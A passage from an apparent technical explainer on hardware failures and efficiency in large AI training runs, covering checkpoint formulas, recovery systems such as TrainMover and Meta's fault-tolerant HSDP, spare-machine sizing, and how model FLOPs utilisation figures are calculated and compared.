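**elapsed time ÷ useful time = (M/t) × e^(R/M) × (e^((t + c)/M) − 1)**

The formula includes the factor e^(R/M) because the chance of completing a restart without another failure is e^(−R/M). Daly found that R scales the whole running time but does not affect the best interval. His simulations include a job that fails every 15 minutes, with 5-minute saves and 10-minute restarts. At an interval of about 9 minutes, his exact formula gives a running time of about 2,500 hours for 500 hours of useful work, while his simpler approximation gives about 1,650. The simulated times closely matched the exact formula.

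The table applies each method to 100,000 GPUs, with a 2.5-second save and a 10-minute restart.

| Method | Failure every 50 minutes | Every 30 minutes | Every 18 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's subtraction, restart only | 80% | 67% | 44% |
| ETTR estimator, Kokolis and colleagues | 78% | 64% | 41% |
| Availability, Saxena and colleagues | 80% | 72% | 61% |
| Exact formula, Daly | 79% | 68% | 54% |

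The choice of formula changes the answer by 20 percentage points when failures are 18 minutes apart on average, but hardly matters when they are 50 minutes apart. Meta's subtraction gives a more pessimistic estimate than Daly's formula because it assumes failures exactly 18 minutes apart. When failures are random, some interrupt a restart before its full 10 minutes are up, and some gaps between failures leave long stretches for training.

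The right formula depends on how the failure rate was measured. A rate per GPU-hour of elapsed time includes failures during restarts, so it belongs in Daly's formula. If a job's log gives the average running time between stoppages, and restarts rarely fail, the availability formula fits better. The ETTR estimator suits shared clusters where failures are hours apart and queueing matters. If Meta's 18 minutes is an average over elapsed time, then about 54% is a better estimate than 44% for a job that saves at the ideal interval.

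### Epoch AI's case that failures will not limit scaling

Epoch AI asked how large a cluster could grow before failures made training impractical. It compared the average time between failures with the time needed to save a checkpoint. At one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a cluster of about 70 million GPUs would fail every 2.5 seconds, which is also how long it would take to save a Llama 3 checkpoint. Epoch AI describes this as the point where the system spends more resources on managing failures than on training. The more exact model in its appendix predicts that a cluster would lose half its time at just under 30 million GPUs. Both sizes are far beyond any existing cluster.

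Epoch AI then considers storing checkpoints in the memory of other GPUs. In the Llama 3 run, each GPU's share of the checkpoint was about 4 gigabytes, compared with its 80 gigabytes of memory. Sending four copies of that share to other GPUs, 16 gigabytes in total, takes 0.32 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. That raises the threshold to about 560 million GPUs.

The copies are safe unless all the GPUs that hold them fail together. For a 60-day run on 1,000 GPUs with two copies, Epoch AI expects one unrecoverable loss in every 533 runs. But its formula and inputs give one in about 32,000, so the method looks safer than the article claims. The formula assumes that failures are independent and that the copies are lost only if all the GPUs holding them fail within the same ten-second step. Failures in a power cut are not independent, and Epoch AI accepts that such events still require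 checkpoints in ordinary storage.

Developers would use a cluster of millions of GPUs to train a larger model, with a larger checkpoint. Epoch AI allows for this and finds limits of 94 billion GPUs or 9 sextillion, depending on how quickly the network's total capacity grows with the cluster. These figures are wrong because the calculation of model size includes the speed of the GPUs but not the length of the run. It gives a model of only 260 million parameters for Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs. Adding a 60-day run lowers the smaller limit to about 40 million GPUs and the larger to under 2 quadrillion, but saving checkpoints would still not be the obstacle.

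Epoch AI's figure differs from Meta's because its loss formula leaves out restart time. The formula contains only c/t and t/(2M), although Epoch AI lists recovery as a source of lost time after a failure and estimates in a note that 128 replicas would need about 5 minutes to read their checkpoints from storage. Adding those 5 minutes to the Llama 3 example raises the loss from 2.1% to about 5%.

The effect on the threshold is much greater. A cluster of roughly 600,000 GPUs would fail once every 5 minutes, and one of 300,000 would fail once every 10 minutes, which is the length of Meta's longest restarts. If Epoch AI's test used the restart time instead of the save time, failures would become a serious problem on a cluster more than a hundred times smaller than 70 million GPUs.

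In-memory checkpoints remove only part of the lost time. On 100,000 GPUs with a failure every 30 minutes, a 0.32-second save would reduce the share of time lost to saving and repeated work from about 5% to 2%. Reading a copy from another GPU's memory would also make loading faster, and Epoch AI assumes that idle machines, less than 1% of the cluster, are ready to replace failed ones. The GPUs would still have to reconnect and complete a slow first step, and in Meta's measurements reconnecting was the stage that clearly took longer on larger clusters.

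Epoch AI's analysis therefore gives good reason to think that saving checkpoints and repeating lost work will not limit the size of training runs. It does not support the broader claim that hardware failures will not limit it, because that also depends on how much time restarts take. Meta's results show that synchronous training runs at 100,000 GPUs already lose a lot of time to restarts, although the exact amount is uncertain.

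Even at 44%, the larger cluster would get more done. It would do the work of 44,000 GPUs that never stopped, whereas 32,000 GPUs at 96% would do the work of about 31,000. Assuming the same MFU, a developer would be using three times as many chips for about 1.4 times the output, which is a poor return, but output would still be rising. With a fixed 10-minute restart and one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, Daly's formula implies that useful output peaks at around 300,000 GPUs. Beyond that, each added GPU would slow the run, because the extra restarts would take away more output than the GPU added.

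*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a cluster of 600,000 GPUs that failed every 5 minutes and took an hour to restart. A job protected only by checkpoints completed at most a few steps in the time that other methods needed to finish training. The assumptions almost guarantee this result, because if failures arrive at a constant rate, the chance of completing an hour-long restart without another failure is about 1 in 160,000.

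The one-hour restart time is a projection that scales the entire restart with the number of GPUs, although Meta found that loading took about the same time at every size. If only the connection time grew in proportion, the restart would take about 27 minutes, and the chance of completing it would still be less than 1 in 200.

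## Keeping a run going when machines fail

Operators can reduce the number of restarts by running health checks on machines before and during a job and removing those that look faulty. This lengthens the mean time to failure (MTTF), which reduces both repeated work and the total time spent restarting. For a job on 100,000 GPUs that fails every 30 minutes and needs 10 minutes to restart, halving the failure rate would raise effective training time from 68% to about 82%, by Daly's formula.

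### Finding the bad machine

When one GPU hangs, the operator sees thousands of GPUs waiting for one another. Every 5 to 20 seconds, Meta's diagnostic tool collects records of shared communication operations from each GPU. It finds the operation blocking the job, then looks for GPUs that never joined it or stalled after joining. Salpekar and colleagues tested the tool by causing about 1,500 hangs in jobs on hundreds of GPUs. It identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and produced a short list that included it in the rest. An analysis takes less than five seconds, even on 32,000 GPUs, and collecting the records does not slow training.

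Even with a short list of suspect servers, the operator must choose between removing them all, including the healthy ones, and spending time on further tests. Removing them all is quicker but uses up spares.

Health checks are least effective at catching silent data corruption, because a chip that only occasionally makes errors can pass a test. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google looked for faulty chips for its first Gemini models by repeating computations, much as Meta did, and by scanning idle machines. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) lists exact repeatability as a strict requirement for Google's TPU systems because it helps with testing and finding failures. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that finding a faulty machine on Google's earlier large runs could still take many hours, as at Meta, and required stopping the job. Google developed a new detection method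 for Gemini 2.5 to shorten the search.

### Standby machines

Some machines will fail however carefully operators test them, and the job then needs replacements. *TrainMover* breaks down the average restart of a production job on 8,192 GPUs, which took 6.47 minutes. Stopping the job took half a minute, and finding replacement machines took 1.5 minutes. The other 4.45 minutes were spent loading the checkpoint (1.56), connecting the GPUs (1.09) and warming up (1.80), which includes compiling code and reserving memory. Any healthy machine on standby saves most of the 1.5 minutes, but only one that is ready to train saves more.

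Getting a standby machine ready is awkward because the training software normally starts up by exchanging data with the other machines, which are busy training. *TrainMover* records what GPUs send one another in the first training step and plays the recording back to the standby, which runs a practice step on its own. The standby also sets up as much of its network connection as it can in advance. After a failure, only the machines that communicated directly with the failed one need to connect to the standby.

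The standby can be prepared before a machine fails by doing a trial run of every role it might have to take over. There are at most three, for the first, middle and last groups of layers, because most GPUs in a language-model job run the same operations on different numbers.

On 1,024 GPUs, *TrainMover* resumed the job within 30 seconds of an unexpected failure, and within 20 seconds when the replacement was planned. A restart with standard software took nearly 300 seconds. These tests assumed the operator found the fault instantly. The 30-second recovery also depends on having a recent copy of the training state in another machine's memory, since loading it from storage takes longer.

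The paper's figure of 55% fewer wasted GPU-hours is a projection to much larger clusters, and it assumes that recovery takes as long as it did on 1,024 GPUs. In the abstract, the saving is relative to the best alternative on 64,000 GPUs, but in the evaluation it is relative to *TrainMover* without a standby on 128,000 GPUs.

Keeping one server idle as a standby can nevertheless gain far more capacity than it gives up. *TrainMover* estimates that on 32,000 GPUs, using one standby to cut recovery from 4.45 minutes to 20 seconds is equivalent to adding 2,400 GPUs. That estimate uses the failure rate of Meta's older A100 cluster. At the rate of Meta's later 32,000-GPU job, the gain would be about 850 GPUs.

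ByteDance keeps four warm standbys for a job on 1,024 machines, enough to cover the 99th-percentile number of failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* reports that requeueing the whole job took markedly longer as jobs grew, while recovery with warm standbys stayed quick at every size. ByteDance also shortened planned stops by updating the software in place. In five changes to the training code, this took about a minute and was 11 times as fast as requeueing the job.

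Standby machines stop helping when they run out. *TrainMover* argues that one or two are enough because machines rarely fail together. But once a standby is in use, its replacement needs time to warm up. If that takes five minutes, the chance of another failure in the meantime is only about 1% for a job on 8,192 GPUs that fails every six hours, but 15% for a job on 100,000 GPUs that fails every half hour. A power cut can also take out more machines at once than a small group of standbys could replace.

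### How many spares to hold

Behind the few warm standbys, the operator needs enough spare machines to stand in for those under repair. The average share of the cluster out of service is:

**share under repair = GPUs removed per failure × repair time in hours ÷ GPU-hours per failure**

If each failure removes one server of eight GPUs for 24 hours, and failures occur once per 50,000 GPU-hours, an average of 0.4% of GPUs are out of service at any time. Epoch AI's assumption that spares make up less than 1% of the cluster is therefore reasonable for this kind of hardware. Some operators hold more spares. Alibaba reserves 6% of its GPUs as backups, according to *TrainMover*.

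The calculation changes when a failure takes out a whole rack. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) analysed a Meta cluster of 1,024 racks, each holding 72 GPUs in trays of two, or about 74,000 GPUs in total. On average, each tray fails once in 20,000 hours and each rack has a fault of its own once in 10,000 hours, so the cluster has a failure about every 31 minutes, or one per 38,000 GPU-hours. Each repair takes 24 hours.

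If the job needs all 72 GPUs in a rack, one broken tray puts the whole rack out of use. The formula then gives an average of 4.6% of racks under repair. A reserve of that size would leave the job short of racks much of the time, so Quirk and colleagues keep 8.6% in reserve, or 22 of the 256 racks in each of four zones.

They also consider using only 64 GPUs in each rack and keeping eight idle, so that a failed tray can be replaced within the rack. Spare racks then fall to 1.4%, but the idle GPUs inside racks bring the total spare capacity to 12.5%. The cluster still gets about 2% more done, because the working GPUs run 3.4% faster by using the power that the idle ones don't need.

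Dividing racks into blocks of 18 GPUs reduces the spares to 2.6%, since each failure removes fewer GPUs. But fewer GPUs then share the fastest connections, and the cluster's output is 17% lower than with full racks. If the job can use only certain multiples of blocks in each zone, some healthy blocks may also be left idle, which cancels part of the saving.

Even with the best stock of spares, only 66–69% of the cluster's GPU time goes into training. With 8.6% of racks in reserve, interruptions cause most of the remaining loss. Each one takes up about nine minutes: one to detect the fault, six to restart, and two to repeat lost work. Quirk and colleagues checked their formulas against a simulation, and the results differed by less than 1%. The simulation used the same assumptions, so it confirms the arithmetic but not the failure rates or repair times.

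A cold spare can do other work, such as running evaluations, until the training job needs it. A warm standby can't easily do this, because preparing it for the job fills most of its memory.

### Copies in other machines' memory

*FFTrainer* makes an in-memory checkpoint, like those Epoch AI considered, after every training step, so almost no work has to be repeated after a failure. Other replicas already hold the same model weights, so each GPU copies only the state that exists nowhere else, usually its share of the optimiser's records. The GPU sends this copy to a neighbouring server's main memory while the network is idle. Healthy machines save the remaining state only if a failure occurs.

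The copying costs almost nothing if it finishes within the step. A step takes about 6*nφ*/*C* seconds, where *n* is the number of tokens each replica processes, *φ* is the number of parameters on each GPU, and *C* is the GPU's speed in operations per second. Sending 12 bytes per parameter over a link of *V* bytes per second takes 12*φ*/*V*. The copy fits if:

**nV / (2C) ≥ 1**

Model size cancels out of the ratio of step time to copy time. For Llama 3, each replica processed about 125,000 tokens per step. With a 50-gigabyte-per-second link and an H100 running at peak speed, a step would take about three times as long as the copy. The copy would therefore fit within a step, although it has to share the link with training traffic.

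*FFTrainer* slowed training by less than 3% in tests on 128 RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* tested the company's own checkpoint system on models of 70 and 256 billion parameters. The system paused training for at most 0.04 seconds per save and lowered MFU by less than 1%.

*FFTrainer* reports a fall in recovery time from 994 seconds to 29, but most of that reduction has little to do with checkpoints. The system it replaced, which also kept copies in memory, spent 813 of the 994 seconds creating software containers and installing programs on the new machine. *FFTrainer* prepares these in advance, as any operator could. The time to reconnect the GPUs and load the state fell from 166 seconds to 16, which is a better measure of what its new methods add.

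The copies are useless if a machine and the neighbour holding its backup fail together. *FFTrainer* estimates that this happens in about 1.7% of recoveries, and also saves a full checkpoint to storage about every 500 steps. The risk is higher if the two machines share a rack, because about one failure in 19 affects a whole rack in the cluster that Quirk and colleagues analysed.

### Restarting one replica while the others train

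Even with these measures, one failed GPU still stops the whole cluster for a while. Meta's fault-tolerant HSDP (hybrid sharded data parallelism) limits most of the recovery to one replica of the model. Replicas interact only when they sum their gradients, so if a GPU fails, its replica can drop out and restart while the others continue with a smaller batch.

The standard Nvidia software for that sum runs mainly on the GPUs, which are poor at handling GPUs joining or leaving. Salpekar and colleagues therefore use the servers' ordinary processors to control which GPUs take part, open and close connections, and handle errors. The GPUs still move and add the numbers. In tests with 2 to 16 GPUs, their version ranged from 7% slower to 3% faster than Nvidia's software.

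Suppose a GPU fails during step 99. The others wait 60 seconds for it before timing out. Some replicas may already have received the full gradient sum, while others have only part of it. Each surviving replica checks whether all its GPUs have finished. If they have, it updates the model and moves on to step 100. If not, it discards the gradients and tries step 99 again. A replica that falls behind later catches up by the same method as the failed one.

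Meanwhile, the failed replica gets a new machine, restarts its software and signals that it is ready. By then the other replicas may be about to train step 200. The returning replica needs the model's state after step 199, but if it simply loaded that state while the others kept training, it would be a step behind again by the time loading finished.

Meta solves this by letting the returning replica take part in step 200 without training. While the others work, it fetches the state from after step 199. At the end of the step, the others contribute their gradients and it contributes zeros, which don't change the total. Every replica receives the same sum. The returning replica applies that sum to the state it has just loaded, so it ends the step with the same model as the others and trains with them in step 201.

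The returning replica has to fetch its state within one training step, which takes about 20 seconds. Each healthy GPU copies its state to its server's main memory, and the GPU in the matching position in the returning replica collects it from there. Requests are spread over all the healthy replicas and use a different network from the one that carries gradients. A small file, updated every step, records each GPU's place in the training data, so the replica doesn't skip or repeat any text.

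### What Meta measured

Salpekar and colleagues tested the system once at full size, on 98,000 H100s in four buildings. The GPUs formed 12 replicas of 8,192 each and trained a model with several trillion parameters. Without failures, the system was as fast as ordinary training. When the researchers shut down one replica, the others stopped for about three minutes, compared with up to ten minutes for a full restart.

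The 60-second wait and the repeated step account for less than half of those three minutes. A system that prevents sudden changes in power use added 45 seconds, and a software bug added another 45. Meta later fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the power delay. It expected these changes to shorten the stall to about 1.5 minutes but had not yet repeated the test.

The whole cluster stalled again when the failed replica rejoined, and the next step took two minutes instead of 20 seconds.

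Meta calculated the increase in effective training time from 44% to 80% using a rate of one failure every 18 minutes. In each 18-minute period, the cluster stops for 3 minutes, runs on 11 of its 12 replicas for 7 minutes, and runs on all 12 for 8 minutes. This gives 80%, although the formula printed in the paper has 11/18 where it should have 11/12. The calculation leaves out the second stall, when the failed replica rejoins. Including it gives 71% for the system as tested, or about 78% if the first stall is cut from 3 minutes to 1.5. With 50 minutes between failures, the tested system would reach about 90%, compared with 80% for full restarts.

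However, one bad chip takes 8,192 GPUs out of training for about ten minutes, a loss of nearly 1,400 GPU-hours. Smaller replicas would lose less, but each replica has to hold the entire training state, so having fewer GPUs means each one needs more memory. Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas and moved some of the optimiser's records to the servers' main memory. A fault that hits every replica, such as a software bug, still forces a full restart from storage.

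### Does the model suffer?

Training on fewer replicas changes the amount of text in each step, which could affect the finished model. Testing this at full size was impractical, so Salpekar and colleagues used 256 GPUs to train models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens, and began shutting down replicas after 200 billion. The harshest setting they describe had two failures in 11,000 steps, each of which removed three replicas for 4,000 steps.

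The training error fluctuated more for a while, but in the end neither it nor the scores on four separate test sets differed noticeably from those of an undisturbed run. Multiplying the size of each update by the square root of the share of replicas still running smoothed out the fluctuations.

The researchers accept that extrapolating from 256 GPUs to 98,000 is questionable, but they point out that developers routinely choose training settings this way. Failures in the harshest test were also thousands of steps apart, whereas a failure every 18 minutes would remove a replica about every 54 steps. The test is therefore better evidence about long absences than about frequent ones.

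PyTorch's *Fault Tolerant Llama* tested frequent failures on a model of only 1 billion parameters, using 300 GPUs in 30 replicas and no checkpoints. With a failure every 60 seconds, the job kept 81% of its normal output over 19 hours. With one every 15 seconds, it kept 13% because most steps failed before finishing, but the model continued to improve. The test exempted one replica from the failures, so there was always a good copy to recover from, which a real job can't guarantee.

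### Google's production run

Google used a similar approach to train Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 TPUs in more than one data centre. When part of the system fails, the job drops the affected slice (a block of connected chips) and continues on the rest. *Gemini 2.5* reports that each interruption lasts tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more when the whole job had to wait for healthy machines. While the slice recovers, the job runs at about 97% of its normal speed.

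Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. About half of the remaining time went to these brief reconfigurations, and the other half to rare cases in which the method failed. Google does not give the failure rate, but if each reconfiguration took 30 seconds, there was one about every 15 minutes. At that rate, ten-minute restarts would have taken up a large part of the run.

This is stronger evidence than Meta's single test because it covers a complete training run of a model that Google released. The run's larger size still reduced its efficiency. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* reports 97% on a similar measure for Gemini 1.0, which Google trained on a smaller scale with older chips.

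### Computing some of the work more than once

Redundant computation avoids both the restart and the missing data. In plain replication, several groups of GPUs process the same share of the text, so the gradient for that share is lost only if every group fails. With three copies, every step needs three times the computation.

SPARe, Lee and colleagues' method, also assigns each share to several replicas but avoids computing the extra copies when it can. With nine replicas and three copies of each share, each replica has a list of three shares. If nothing fails, each replica computes only the first share on its list. If a replica fails, the survivors also compute the second share on their lists, and SPARe reorders the lists so that the survivors cover all nine shares in as few rounds as possible.

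The first failure is expensive. Eight replicas cannot cover nine shares in one round, so they need two, and every later step takes about twice as long until the next full restart. Further failures add little, because two rounds from eight replicas could cover 16 shares. With *N* replicas and *r* copies of each share, the average number of failures before some share is lost is about:

**failures survived ≈ Γ(1/r) / r × N^(1 − 1/r)**

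Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For 600 replicas and 20 copies, the paper gives an average of 426 failures. The average computation per step is 2.8 times normal, compared with 20 times for plain replication.

The evidence for SPARe comes from theory and simulation, not from a real training cluster. On a simulated cluster of 600,000 GPUs, training with SPARe took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as it would have without failures, so even at best the cluster did less than half the work it could have. Plain replication took 3.9 to 6.1 times as long.

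The simulation also uses an optimistic figure for how quickly a job can respond to a failure. It assumes that the surviving replicas detect the failure at the next gradient exchange and drop the failed replica in a tenth of a second, whereas Meta's cluster stalled for three minutes. With failures five minutes apart, as in the simulation, three-minute stalls would take up most of the running time.

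Lee and colleagues did not compare SPARe with a system that continues without the failed replica. With 1,000 replicas, such a system would lose 0.1% of the text in a step. SPARe doubles the computation to keep that text, which makes every update the same as in a run without failures. If Meta's accuracy result also holds for large models, this benefit rarely justifies the extra computation.

### When each remedy starts to pay

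The cluster sizes below are rough estimates that assume one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. For example, a standby server with eight GPUs uses up eight GPU-hours for every hour it waits. If it saves four minutes per failure, it saves as many GPU-hours as it uses up on a cluster of about 2,500 GPUs.

| Remedy | Pays from about | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Health checks and removal of bad servers | 500 GPUs | Removing lemon nodes cut failures of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4% |
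| Warm standby | 2,500 GPUs | Saves four minutes per failure |
| Copies in other machines' memory | 2,000–6,000 GPUs | Slows training by 1–3% but replaces saves every 30 minutes |
| Recovery of one replica | 32,000–100,000 GPUs | Full restarts cost only 3–5% at 32,000 GPUs, but far more at 100,000 |
| Redundant computation | 250,000 GPUs, in theory | With 10-minute restarts, ordinary training falls to about 40% of its potential output, similar to SPARe in simulation |

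## Measuring how much of the hardware's speed is used

Even a run that never stops leaves more than half of its chips' speed unused. MFU measures the share it does use:

**MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of one chip)**

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass through the model takes two, because the chip multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a total. The backward pass takes four, because the chip has to work out how the error depends on each parameter and on the output of the previous layer, and each of these calculations takes two operations.

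### A worked example

Nvidia publishes a benchmark in which 576 H100s train Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's Llama 3 models. Each step takes 17.2 seconds and covers 252 sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the job processes about 120,000 tokens a second. At 6 operations per parameter per token, training the 405 billion parameters takes 2.9 × 10^17 operations a second. Each chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second, which gives a combined peak of 5.7 × 10^17, so model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is 51%.

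Nvidia gives 55.8% for the same run, mainly because it also counts attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another. The number of operations attention needs depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses a formula from Google's PaLM model that adds 12 × layers × width × text length to the operations per token, where width is the number of values the model holds for each token.

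Attention adds 8% to the operation count for the 405-billion-parameter model at 8,192 tokens, and more than a quarter for the 8-billion-parameter model in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026). Llama 3's training ended with texts of up to 131,072 tokens. At that length, attention takes more operations than everything else in the model, so the rule of six would leave out more than half of the work.

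### Choices that change the figure

A slower training run can have a higher MFU than a faster one if the two use different numerical precision, because a chip's peak speed is higher with less precise numbers. An H100's peak is 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones. When Nvidia ran its benchmark mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, training was 53% faster, but MFU fell from 55.8% to 42.7% because the peak used to calculate it had doubled. Measured against the 16-bit peak, the 8-bit run's MFU would have been 85%.

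*Format-Aware Fusion* covers training with 4-bit numbers but deliberately calculates MFU against the 16-bit peak. Its "BF16 MFU" therefore measures training speed by a 16-bit standard and could in principle exceed 100%. The paper also corrects the advertised peak. Nvidia's headline speed for a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs works out to 5,000 trillion operations a second per GPU, but it applies only to "sparse" arithmetic, which skips zeros arranged in a set pattern. The peak for ordinary arithmetic is half that, so dividing by the advertised speed would halve the MFU.

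In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. Reflection AI's Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion of them for each token. The company reports 21% MFU for pretraining, counting only these active parameters. Counting all 501 billion would give 450%, which is obviously wrong. The error would be harder to spot in a model with four times as many total as active parameters, where a true MFU of 12% would look like a very good 48%. *CCL-Bench 1.0* uses the total when a mixture-of-experts model's active count is unknown, so its MFU figures for those models could be far too high.

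The result also depends on when speed is measured. Nvidia times the last of 50 steps, because speed fluctuates at the start, and it trains on synthetic data. Its result therefore shows what the hardware and software can do under good conditions rather than over a whole run, since it leaves out failures, slow starts and most delays in reading real text from storage.

### Communication and idle gaps

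GPUs spend part of each training step exchanging data. In Llama 3's main layout, each GPU handled the gradients for about 3.2 billion parameters. Each gradient takes up four bytes, so sending them all over a 50-gigabyte-per-second link takes about a quarter of a second. Fetching the updated weights takes about half that. A step lasted about 6.7 seconds, so these transfers would make it nearly 6% longer if the GPUs stopped calculating while they ran. Engineers avoid most of this delay by sending some gradients while the GPUs are still calculating others.

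Hiding the traffic behind the calculations gets harder as the cluster grows. With four times as many GPUs and the same batch of text, the calculations in each step would take 1.7 seconds, but the traffic would still take nearly 0.4 seconds. Connections also tend to be slower across a large cluster. *MoFa* (2025), a method for predicting training speed, measures connection speeds on a small cluster and then reduces them to account for the size of a larger one. At the top level of Meta's network, the switches had only a seventh of the capacity needed for every GPU to communicate at full speed. Meta therefore used those routes mainly for exchanges between replicas, which can tolerate more delay.

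A second loss comes from dividing the model's layers among groups of GPUs that work like an assembly line. At the start of a step, the later groups wait for the first pieces of the batch to reach them. At the end, the groups that finish first wait for the others. With *p* groups, *v* separate blocks of layers in each group, and *m* pieces of the batch per replica, the loss is:

**idle time ÷ working time = (p − 1) / (v × m)**

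When Meta went from 8,192 GPUs to 16,384 for Llama 3, it kept the total batch the same, so each replica's share fell from 32 sequences to 16. MFU fell from 43% to 41%, and Meta attributes the drop to the smaller share. Llama 3 had 16 groups with about eight layers each. If each layer was a separate block and each sequence was a separate piece, idle time would have risen from 6% of working time to 12%, which by itself would have reduced MFU from 43% to just under 41%.

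Another doubling would leave eight sequences for 16 groups. At most eight groups could work at once, so at least half of the GPUs would be idle unless engineers enlarged the batch or changed the layout.

Nvidia's benchmark avoids this problem by enlarging the batch in proportion to the number of GPUs. Each replica gets 63 sequences, which keeps idle time below 2%. MFU falls only from 55.8% on 576 GPUs to 54.5% on 2,304. Doing the same on 16,384 GPUs would require a batch of about 59 million tokens, 3.5 times Llama 3's. Developers can't enlarge the batch indefinitely, because beyond some size the extra text in each step improves the model less. Nvidia's high MFU on a few thousand GPUs is therefore a poor predictor of the MFU the same chips would reach in a frontier run.

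Utilisation falls further in the 8-bit version of the benchmark, from 42.7% to 38.9% over the same increase in size. This is probably because faster calculation leaves less time for communication to run alongside it.

### Memory and uneven work

GPUs also lose speed when they run short of memory. They have to keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass needs them, and the first group in the assembly line keeps the most. According to *MoFa*'s formula, the first of 16 groups of eight blocks stores about a quarter more than the last. If the results don't fit, the GPUs lose time calculating some of them twice. Meta's engineers reduced memory use enough to avoid this for texts of 8,192 tokens.

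Some operations, such as rescaling the numbers between layers, do very little arithmetic on a lot of data, so the GPU spends most of its time moving data to and from memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that "GPU utilisation" may stay high during these operations while MFU drops. Many monitoring screens show GPU utilisation, but it records only whether the GPU is running something, so it can be close to 100% on a job with an MFU of 20%.

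GPUs also wait when work is divided unevenly. The last group of GPUs has to turn the model's output into predictions and calculate the error, so Meta gave the first and last groups one fewer layer than the others. In a mixture-of-experts model, some experts may receive more tokens than others, and the GPUs holding the less-used experts then have to wait.

Memory limits and uneven work depend mostly on the chip, the model and the layout, so a larger cluster doesn't necessarily make them worse. Slow servers become a bigger problem as the cluster grows, because one is enough to delay a synchronous job. If one server in 10,000 is slow at any given moment, a job on 1,024 servers has a 10% chance of including at least one slow server, and a job on 12,500 has a 71% chance.

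### Published figures

| Training run | Date | MFU | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, 8,192 H100s | 2024 | 43% | Meta's figure for this layout, 16-bit peak |
| Llama 3 405B, 16,384 H100s | 2024 | 41% | The same, with half as much text per replica |
| Llama 3 405B, 16,384 H100s, long texts | 2024 | 38% | The same, with texts of 131,072 tokens |
| Nvidia benchmark, 2,304 H100s | Undated | 54% in 16-bit, 39% in 8-bit | Last of 50 steps on synthetic data, each against its own peak |
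| Reflection AI's Beam, pretraining | 2026 | 21%, or 18% with slow periods after restarts | Active parameters, 16-bit peak |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 32–36% | Unofficial, probably an average over the whole run |
| xAI | 2026 | 11% | Press report of an internal memo, scope unclear |

Beam uses less than 5% of its parameters for each token, but the GPUs still have to store all of them and send tokens to whichever GPUs hold the right experts. The GPUs therefore do much less arithmetic for every byte they store or move, so Beam's low figure doesn't necessarily mean that Reflection AI's engineers did a worse job than Meta's.

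In April 2026, Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* quoted a memo in which Michael Nicolls, president of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, called its training performance "embarrassingly low" and planned to improve it significantly within two months. The article gave no number. The Information, a technology news site, reported that xAI's MFU had been around 11% in the weeks before its report, citing one unnamed person who had seen the data in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company told the site that this was appallingly low, although most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%.

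Neither article makes clear whether the 11% describes one training job or all of xAI's roughly 500,000 GPUs. An average over all of them would also count chips not assigned to any job. If half the chips were assigned to jobs, effective training time was 80%, and the jobs' own MFU was 27.5%, the average would be 11%.

A later article, IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*, is consistent with that reading. It reports that Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, used less than half of its computing capacity in 2025. However, the article doesn't define capacity, and its figure is for a period before the weeks the memo covers.

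Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* offers another explanation, based on a report by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank. Colossus 1 mixed about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, so in a synchronous job the faster chips would wait for the slower ones. This can explain only a small part of the shortfall. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, and the GB200's peak is about 2.5 times as high. If every chip ran at the H100's pace, the cluster would reach 88% of its combined peak, which would lower an MFU of 40% to about 35%.

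*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX, which had bought xAI, encountered latency (communication delays) and mismatched chips when it connected Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Latency could reduce utilisation more than the mix of chips, especially in a job spread over several sites, but the size of the effect is unknown.

The GPT-4 figure is also less well sourced than people might assume from how often it is repeated. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026), a paper on simulating cluster failures, attributes an average utilisation of 32–36% to OpenAI and gives it as an example of the effect of failures. OpenAI has not published such a figure, and its GPT-4 technical report withheld details of the hardware and training compute.

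The range matches one in a July 2023 article by SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter that relied on unnamed sources. It estimated that OpenAI had used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days to perform 2.15 × 10^25 operations. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, so the MFU would be 35% for a 90-day run and 32% for a 100-day run. The range may therefore come almost entirely from uncertainty about how long the run took.

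If so, the 34% figure is an average over all elapsed time, including stoppages, and is not directly comparable with Llama 3's 41%. Failures may have lowered the 34% figure, but they probably can't explain most of the gap between it and 100%, because Llama 3 lost less than a tenth of its time to stoppages.

### Why reinforcement learning uses chips less evenly

In pretraining, every step processes the same amount of text, and the GPUs can work on all the tokens in a sequence at once. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write a batch of attempts before the trainer can update the weights.

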